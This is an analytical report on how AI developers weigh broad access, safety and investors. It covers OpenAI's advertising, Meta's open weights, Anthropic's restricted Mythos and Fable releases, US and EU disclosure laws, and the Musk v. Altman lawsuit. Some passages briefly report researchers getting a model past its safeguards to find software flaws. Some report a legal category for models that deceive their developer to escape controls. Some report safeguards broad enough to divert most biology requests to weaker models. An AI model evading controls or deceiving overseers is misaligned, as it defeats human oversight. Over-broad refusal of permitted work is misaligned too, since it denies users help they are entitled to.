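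The promise about decisions is the least developed, since Altman described no process for involving anyone outside the AI laboratories. One possible model, favoured by Seger and colleagues, is an assembly of people chosen by lot, who hear from experts and then make recommendations. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) proposes levels for measuring how far an organisation has moved towards democratic control. Its examples of first steps are Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public helped write principles for a model, though a company that asks the public for advice can still ignore it.

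### From shared research to a product for everyone

OpenAI's 2015 certificate limited its mention of open source with the words "when applicable". In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever wrote to his co-founders that the "open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was fine not to share the science. OpenAI released the email in 2024 during its dispute with Musk. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said publicly that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much it published.

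The first famous case came a year later with OpenAI's language model GPT-2. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company announced that it would withhold the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications" and release a much smaller one. It then published larger versions in stages. Solaiman (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the gaps between releases allowed time to weigh the risks and benefits of each size.

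By August 2019 OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions already available. It also knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, and two graduate students with no background in language modelling had also replicated it. In November OpenAI released the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, partly to give other developers a test case of a full staged release.

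Altman later came to see the worry as misplaced. He was probably right about the danger, but the delay was only nine months and nobody knew in advance how dangerous the model would be. OpenAI could also slow down between stages but could not take back a version it had already published. That flaw matters more for stronger models, and the safe use of a small model is weak evidence that a larger one will be safe.

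Altman credits the episode with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing successive systems so that society can adapt to each. OpenAI now does this mostly through products that run on computers it controls. It has since published the weights of some models, but it offers its best-known ones as a service. The debate about when to share weights ended with OpenAI usually keeping them private and largely adopting Sutskever's reading of "open". Altman and Pachocki describe the same history as three phases: research, then products, and now making advanced AI "abundant, affordable, safe, useful, and easy enough" for everyone.

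### How advertising pays for free use

Altman called advertising a "last resort" in May 2024, according to Storyboard18, and cited infrastructure costs when he adopted it in January 2026. OpenAI announced the ads with the worldwide launch of ChatGPT Go, a plan that costs $8 a month in the United States and, like the free tier, would carry ads.

At the annual rate that OpenAI reported in August, ads brought in less than $1 a year for each weekly user, compared with the $96 a year that a Go subscriber pays at the American price. Ad income per user should rise as advertising spreads beyond the roughly 40 countries that had it then.

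Whether free use serves access or profit depends on a sum that outsiders cannot do. A free user is worth

a + qs − c

to the company each year, where a is advertising income, q is the chance that the user starts paying, s is the profit from a subscription and c is the cost of serving the user. Suppose a is $1, q is 2% and s is $60. The user then brings in $2.20. If serving that person costs $2, free use is ordinary marketing. If it costs $5, OpenAI gives up $2.80, and is either paying for access or betting on future growth. OpenAI doesn't publish c.

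Advertising can therefore serve both profit and broad access, because the revenue a user brings in offsets the cost of serving them. The two goals diverge again where people have little to spend. Advertisers pay less to reach them, so a company that cared only about profit would give them lower usage limits than people in rich countries. OpenAI has promised that its advertising will always support its mission and wider access, but its advertising principles do not reserve any share of the revenue for free use.

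Those principles do contain a clear ranking: "We prioritize user trust and user experience over revenue." None of the five general principles is as firm about money. OpenAI reported in March that, by its own measures, the ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics". By August, most campaigns used bidding based on clicks or results, which gives OpenAI a reason to want conversations that end in a purchase.

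During the Super Bowl in February 2026, Anthropic mocked advertising in chatbots. According to AIChief, Altman replied that Anthropic served an expensive product to "rich people" and that more people used ChatGPT for free in Texas than used Claude in the whole United States. The comparison favours OpenAI if access means the number of users, but it leaves out the quality of the model that free users get.

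### Meta's case for open weights

Meta offered a different kind of access and was unusually frank about what it stood to gain. In February 2023 it gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone leaked them within about a week, as Seger and colleagues recount. Meta let anyone download later Llama models, under a licence that required the very largest companies to ask permission.

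In a public letter in July 2024, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models would spread the benefits of AI and keep power from being concentrated in a few companies. He also argued that they were good for Meta, which did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system the way its apps depended on Apple's. He expected outside developers to improve the tools around Llama, and he said that giving the models away would not undercut Meta's revenue because its business did not rely on selling access to them.

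That last argument is persuasive, but it makes access depend on Meta's business. If Meta started selling its models, or if competitors gained more than Meta did from free copies, the same reasoning would favour withholding the weights. In a July 2025 letter about "personal superintelligence", Zuckerberg still wanted to share the benefits as broadly as possible, but wrote that new safety concerns meant Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much commercial interest also contributed, and neither letter committed Meta to publishing anything. People who had already downloaded Llama could keep it, so the change affected only future models.

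### Mythos for some, Fable for others

Anthropic initially restricted the release of Mythos but soon widened it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Fable 5 launched publicly in June, less than three months after the first Mythos model.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out who can get fewer cybersecurity restrictions, including on Mythos 5.2:

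| Tier | Who may apply | Typical work | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Testing power grids, flight systems and bank transfers | Up to 25 | None |

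Anthropic decides on applications, and it reviews those for the top tier "in collaboration with the US government". Individuals must prove their identity, and free-plan users cannot apply. A rejected applicant may try again after seven days. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Life scientists have a separate programme and waited longer. In August, Anthropic was still limiting biology and chemistry researchers to its weaker Opus models while it arranged access with the government.

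Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to vetted users and Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone else. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company wrote that Fable's safeguards let it offer the model "to all users", but the plans listed in its document *Claude Fable 5.2* are all paid. Mythos and Fable cost the same per word processed, so price limits access to both models.

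When the safeguards flag a question about cybersecurity or biology, a less capable model usually answers it. At the June launch, Anthropic estimated that this happened in less than 5% of sessions, but a few users could be affected far more often. If one user in 25 were a biologist and all their sessions triggered the safeguards, the average would be only 4%. Anthropic admitted that Fable 5 would pass most biology and chemistry requests to a less capable model, and that it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release Fable 5 sooner.

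The government also restricted access to Fable. On 12 June, three days after the launch, it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to find some software flaws despite its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The government approved a set of American organisations to get Mythos back on 26 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. In *Anthropic's AI models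 are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) described the result as a fragile truce.

### Concentrated power against irreversible release

Critics of restricted release argue that it gives too much power to whoever decides who gets access, such as a company choosing which security teams get the best tools. The June order shows that a government can use this power too, and foreign partners were still waiting for access when the first American organisations had regained it. Altman and Pachocki go further, writing that a good future cannot be one in which a few institutions control most of the capability. But OpenAI evidently accepts exceptions to broad access, since it also vets applicants for some of its biology tools.

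The usual reply is that a developer can widen access later but cannot undo the release of weights. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model is worth $1bn a month to the public, but there is a 10% chance that it also lets attackers do $20bn of damage a month, which everyone would discover after one month. Over a year, a service that the developer can switch off is worth

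0.9 × $12bn + 0.1 × ($1bn − $20bn) = $8.9bn.

If the developer publishes the weights, the damage continues, and the expected value is

0.9 × $12bn + 0.1 × 12 × ($1bn − $20bn) = −$12bn.

The example assumes that nobody repairs the flaws and that a service and a set of weights are equally useful. But defenders would repair many of the flaws, and weights have the advantage that no company or government can switch them off. The reply is also weaker if others soon build the same thing. According to Seger and colleagues, Google withheld the code for an image-generation technique to prevent misuse, but one person reproduced it in 11 days.

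The two arguments can both be right, because one is about who decides and the other is about what they release. A developer could withhold the weights and let an independent body write the rules for who gets access and hear complaints. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) asks for government decisions to follow a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic meets part of that standard by publishing its own criteria for cybersecurity access, but it also judges the applications and any misuse.

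### Is access the least precise of the three goals?

The texts mostly define broad access less clearly than safety or investors' interests. Safety frameworks contain thresholds, even if companies write and interpret them, and investors have shares, votes and accounts. OpenAI's promise of a personal AGI and Anthropic's aim of reaching as many users as possible have nothing similar. An important exception is OpenAI's mission-only rule on safety, which has a vague boundary, though a committee at least has the job of applying it.

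Developers are precise, however, when they limit or sell access. Anthropic's programme specifies 75 users, 25 users and a two-day target. OpenAI set a price of $8. The old cap on investors' returns also specified how much of the gains would go to the nonprofit. Companies can therefore write exact rules about access, but they usually avoid exact rules that would oblige them to provide more of it.

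Cost is probably the main reason the documents are less specific about access than about safety. A fixed allowance for every free user would cost more with each new user, while a safety threshold costs nothing until a model reaches it. Vagueness is also convenient because access can mean several things. For example, a company that closes its research can point to its free product, and one that charges for its product can point to its charity. Finally, people who never got access are hard to organise, whereas investors and safety regulators can demand specific terms.

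Another reason, an honest one, is that nobody knows which future capabilities will be safe to share. But a developer could allow for that and still promise to give free users, within a year, a model as good as the one its paying customers have today, except in named areas such as cybersecurity and biology. The cost might be manageable because prices fall. Anthropic charged 20% less for Fable 5.2 in November than for Fable 5 in June.

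## What must be disclosed, and who can enforce a stated priority?

An outsider who wants to hold a developer to its stated priorities needs evidence of what the company did and somebody with a legal right to act on it. Disclosure rules supply part of that evidence, although lawmakers wrote most of them for investors, tax officials or emergency planners.

| Source | What an outsider can learn | Timing | What backs it up |
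|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware PBC benefit statement | How the company pursued its public benefit, if someone shares the statement | At least every two years, to stockholders | No fine in the statute |
| Nonprofit tax return | Income, grants, executives' pay, a short mission summary | Every year | Loss of tax exemption after three missed years |
| Stock-market filings | Accounts, risks, directors, changes to the certificate | Every quarter; within four business days for many major events | Federal enforcement and investors' lawsuits |
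| California's SB 53 | Safety framework; a report on each new frontier model | In force since January 2026; incidents go to the state within 15 days | Up to $1m per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety framework | From 1 January 2027; incidents go to the state within 72 hours | Up to $1m for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same as in California | From the start of 2027 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 |
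| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Some summaries of frameworks and model reports; regulators get fuller versions | Duties since August 2025; incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Since August 2026, fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15m if that is higher |

The details of the New York and Illinois laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The main duties in California and New York apply to developers with more than $500m in annual revenue.

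At the $50bn in annualised revenue that OpenAI reportedly described to investors, the company takes in enough to cover a $1m penalty in about ten minutes. An EU fine of 3% of that revenue would be $1.5bn.

### The yearly report that Delaware does not require

Many states require public benefit corporations to publish a yearly report on their mission, including Nevada, where xAI was incorporated. By default, Delaware requires only a statement to stockholders at least once every two years, under Section 366 of its code. The statement must cover the company's objectives, its standards for measuring progress and its own assessment of the results. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its certificate or bylaws require this.

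OpenAI must publish a yearly report only because it promised the two attorneys general that it would. Anthropic made no such agreement, but the difference matters less in practice now that its shares are listed. Anyone can buy one, so a statement sent to every stockholder would be very unlikely to stay secret.

The listing also makes changes of purpose harder to miss. When xAI gave up its benefit status in 2024, most people did not notice for a year. A listed company must generally announce an amendment to its certificate within four business days, unless it has already described the amendment in the papers for a stockholder vote.

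### Laws that enforce a company's own words

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This turns part of a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but the law doesn't set a level of acceptable risk, and the company still chooses what to promise.

OpenAI's two frameworks show how much that choice matters. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with SB 53 and the EU code, is the document that exposes it to California's penalties. Not For Private Gain found that this framework lacks several commitments in the older *Preparedness Framework*, including the one to stop development when a model reaches critical capabilities. The older framework provides for outside testing, while the newer one says that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The older one also covers models used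 inside the company, whereas the newer one mostly covers those released outside it.

The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. SB 53 covers loss of control of a model when it causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1bn in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it would probably depend on the deception category, and lawyers could dispute whether the attack meets nearly every part of that definition.

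The European rules give regulators more information. Signing the code of practice is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the AI Act's duties apply either way, and the code is a convenient way to show compliance. Signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries where these help to reduce risk.

Illinois's audits could address the largest weakness in the American laws, which mostly rely on a company's own account of its compliance. Auditors will still need a clear rule, so it would be much easier for them to check whether a developer ran the tests it promised than to certify that it put safety before profit.

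### Do companies disclose what they should?

Older evidence shows that benefit corporations often ignore a reporting duty when nobody checks. Murray (2015), in *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, found that fewer than one in ten early benefit corporations had complied with state reporting requirements. Fisch and Solomon cited an even lower count from Nevada, one report among 697 companies. Most of these companies were small and new, and some may have been barely active, so the results probably exaggerate how often a large developer with a legal department would ignore the law.

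AI companies have done better on promises that attracted public attention. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the public conduct of 16 companies against a rubric based on eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

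A zero on that measure means a company published no evidence of meeting the commitment. Its security might be excellent, and it may have a good reason to keep the details from thieves. But outsiders have little reason to trust a promise they cannot check, and the study recommends that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form others can verify.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published that December by researchers at Stanford and other universities, covers a wider range of information, from training data to the effects of a model after release. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 a year earlier to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image developer Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed the questions and added companies, so the fall overstates how much less any one developer disclosed. The spread of scores is more informative, because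 IBM's score shows that a company can disclose most of this information and stay in business. None of these laws or scores shows whether a board followed its stated order of priorities.

### What stays private, and what a lawsuit brought out

The documents that would show how a board applied its priorities are mostly unpublished. The full agreement behind Anthropic's trust was still private in October 2026. OpenAI's unpublished documents include those defining the Safety and Security Committee's powers and the records of its two formal requests for delay. Not For Private Gain also found that OpenAI had not published the agreement on staff and resources for the Foundation, the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, or the membership of the three committees open only to independent directors.

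Incident reports are also partly hidden. California exempts those it receives under SB 53 from public-records requests and will publish anonymised summaries starting in 2027. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed report of a security failure could help future attackers. The danger of publishing a committee's membership is less clear.

Litigation has opened more of OpenAI's records than any disclosure rule. Outsiders had spent years piecing together its caps on investors' returns from press reports and stray remarks. A January 2026 ruling in Elon Musk's lawsuit, reproduced in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, simply lists the caps that Microsoft negotiated:

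| Microsoft's investment | Most it could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $1bn in 2019 | $20bn | 20 |
| $2bn in 2021 | $12bn | 6 |
| $10bn in 2023 | $60bn, rising 20% a year from 2025 | 6 at first |

The same ruling puts the overall cap in OpenAI's 2019 company "north of $250 billion", an amount investors had to receive before the nonprofit got any of the remaining returns. A donor who read the 2019 announcement would have learned that there was a cap, but not how much investors had to receive before the nonprofit did. The ruling also records that OpenAI moved all its employees, and substantially all the intellectual property developed by then, from the nonprofit to the for-profit.

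### Who can sue over a mission?

OpenAI's mission is meant to benefit all of humanity, and Anthropic's certificate uses similar words. Very few of those beneficiaries can ask a court to enforce them:

| Group | What it can enforce | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholders | The directors' duty to balance interests | A minimum stake and strong legal protection for directors |
| Attorneys general | A nonprofit's charitable purpose; OpenAI's 2025 agreements | Little comparable power where no charity controls the company |
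| Donors | Specific terms attached to their gifts, in some states | They must prove the terms and sue in time |
| Regulators | Safety and consumer laws, including bans on misleading statements | They enforce those laws, not the mission as a whole |
| Employees | Protection against retaliation for some reports | It does not let them enforce the mission |
| Users and the public | Compensation for their own injuries | No general right to enforce the mission |

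The last row still matters because someone who thinks OpenAI put investors first by releasing a model too early, but who has not yet been harmed, has no obvious claim. Several families have sued OpenAI over deaths in which they say ChatGPT played a part, but they can do so without relying on its mission.

Anthropic's trust has a version of the same gap. As a purpose trust, it has no named beneficiary who could complain. According to the 2023 account by Anthropic's outside lawyers, the trust agreement let the company and stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough go to court to enforce it, but not the public.

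### Musk's case as a donor

*Musk v. Altman* tested whether a donor can enforce a stated priority. Musk had given OpenAI about $38m, including $5m a quarter for a time and the rent on its offices until September 2020. He sued in a California state court in early 2024, dropped that case, and filed a new one in federal court in August. He argued that Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI had turned a charity into a closed, profit-seeking company, and that Microsoft had helped.

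OpenAI first argued that Musk had no right to sue. California courts had long let only the attorney general enforce a charitable trust, meaning property that someone must use for a particular charitable purpose. In 1964 the state's supreme court extended the right to trustees and others with a "sufficient special interest", partly because an attorney general cannot watch every charity. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that a donor who creates such a trust has that interest. She relied on a later California case in which a donor who had funded a UCLA professorship in heart and chest surgery sued when the university failed to appoint a qualified person.

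Musk had also sent his money through intermediaries, including funds that legally owned it once he paid it in. The judge held that he still had his right because he had advised the funds to give to OpenAI and they had done so. She reasoned that ruling otherwise would greatly reduce enforcement of many charitable trusts.

Musk still had to prove that a trust existed. Fortune (2025) reported that the judge thought this question would decide the whole case. A gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a separate trust, but a gift for a specific purpose can. Musk said he had donated on the terms that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and would be open source. OpenAI replied that he had made an ordinary donation. The judge found enough evidence on both sides to require a trial.

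So even a complete victory would have enforced only the terms of Musk's gifts. Neither term was about safety, and a court could have upheld both without deciding how OpenAI should weigh safety against profit. A nonprofit could have met both terms by recklessly publishing everything, and would have broken the open-source term by keeping its models closed, however carefully it released them.

The best evidence for Musk came from Brockman's private notes. In November 2017, after he and Altman had assured Musk that they supported the nonprofit, Brockman wrote about a possible switch to a benefit corporation: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." Musk's own conduct was evidence against him. He had proposed attaching OpenAI to his company Tesla, and according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman ends not with a bang, but a whimper* (2026), he had negotiated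 for majority ownership of a for-profit OpenAI.

Musk sought $150bn, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring (Free Press Journal, *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*). He added the last two demands only weeks before the trial, and the defendants objected that this disrupted their preparation (Daily Journal, *Judge closes Musk-OpenAI hearing, signals possible split trial ahead*, 2026). He dropped his fraud claims in late April (Mekelburg and Burnson, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*, 2026).

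### A verdict about dates

Three claims reached the jury. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives the cut-off date for each:

| Claim | Against | Cut-off | Jury's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman, the OpenAI Foundation | August 2021 | Too late |
| Unjust enrichment, or keeping a benefit unfairly | The same three and OpenAI Group | August 2022 | Too late |
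| Aiding the breach of trust | Microsoft | November 2021 | Not reached |

California allows three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for this kind of unjust enrichment. Each period starts when the person suing discovers the facts behind the claim or reasonably should have. Musk said he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, when Microsoft's $10bn investment became public.

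OpenAI had evidence that Musk knew much earlier. Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019. Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the new company. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". But the judge had found no evidence that Altman told Musk the size of the profit cap or that nearly everything had moved out of the nonprofit.

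On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* reports that the verdict form's instructions were to skip all remaining questions once the jurors had answered "yes" to those on time limits for the first two claims. They therefore never considered whether a trust existed, whether anyone had broken it, or whether Microsoft had helped.

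The jury was advisory because the remaining claims were for a judge to decide. Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict immediately and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" to support it, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). She issued her written order on 20 May.

The jurors found that any claim Musk had was brought too late, so the court ruled against him without deciding whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Both sides have claimed more than that. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding confirmed that the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the jurors did not reach OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted in bad faith, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk wrote that the only open question was when Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves "by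 stealing a charity", though the jurors made no finding that they had.

Time limits on lawsuits are reasonable because memories fade and investors need legal certainty, but they work poorly when a mission changes in small steps. A donor may have too little evidence of a breach after the first step, and by the time the pattern is clear, it may be too late to challenge the steps that mattered most.

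### The appeal that has not started

Musk promised to appeal, but part of his case is still open. In 2025 the judge split the case in two and postponed the claims about competition and false advertising, along with OpenAI's claims against Musk. A party can usually appeal only when the whole case is over. On 19 May Musk asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, which would let him appeal immediately.

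Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal analysis covering events up to August, reported that the judge had not ruled on the request and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal. Reports that a Musk company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering California, concern xAI's separate claim that OpenAI stole trade secrets.

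An appeal would be difficult. The question of when Musk should have known is mainly one of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. The use of an advisory jury, which is unusual, adds a complication. Shari Diamond, a law professor who studies juries, told Bloomberg Law that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, so the judge's own findings count instead (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026). If Musk won the appeal, there would likely be more proceedings on whether there was a trust and a breach. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor at Syracuse University, said of those questions that it was "not quite clear whether we ever will get to see them" (Syracuse University College of Law, *Professor Shubha Ghosh Weighs in on a Possible Appeal by Elon Musk*).

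Meanwhile the dispute has moved away from the mission. In June the judge expressed doubt about the competition claims, citing "fierce competition" in AI. In July she appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate everything still unresolved, as MLex (2026) reported. Musk's companies also have a separate competition suit in Texas, due for trial in March 2027. A mediated settlement would probably end the last chance of a ruling on the donor's claim.

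### Attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission

The attorneys general have stronger enforcement tools than a donor. Under the 2025 agreement, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can hire experts at the OpenAI Foundation's expense, and he has since sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. But the attorneys general can also agree to weaken the agreement. Jesse Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price, it "wouldn't surprise" him if the company asked for changes. Members of the public could object, but they are not parties to the agreement.

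Federal regulators matter more for Anthropic, which has no charity above it. In mid-October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). These demands do not mean the FTC has found that anyone broke the law. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models.

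The FTC is using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, and unfair if it causes them substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Neither definition depends on whether directors put the mission first. But a developer that advertises its caution while skipping its own safety tests might be acting deceptively, so a public principle can have legal consequences even if it isn't a binding contract.

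Securities law works similarly for Anthropic's new stockholders. If the company misled them about its safeguards and the share price fell when the truth came out, they could sue for their losses. The compensation would go to investors, even if other people had suffered most of the harm.

Under all these rules, a company can lower its legal risk by promising less, which is a weakness. It is much harder to prove that a developer spoke falsely when it said it would "pursue" safety than when it promised a particular test before every release. Laws that dictate some of the content, as SB 53 does for frameworks, reduce this problem but leave the developer a lot of discretion.

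### What employees can do

Employees are usually the first to learn that a developer has broken a promise. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and, in most cases, share those reports with officers and directors at least every quarter.

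That could get information to a board that managers would prefer to keep uninformed. OpenAI's directors complained in 2023 that they had been kept uninformed. But the protection may not cover engineers outside the safety teams, or reports about a decision to favour revenue, which may be neither illegal nor catastrophic. An employee can sue over retaliation but cannot ask the court to make the directors follow the company's stated priorities.
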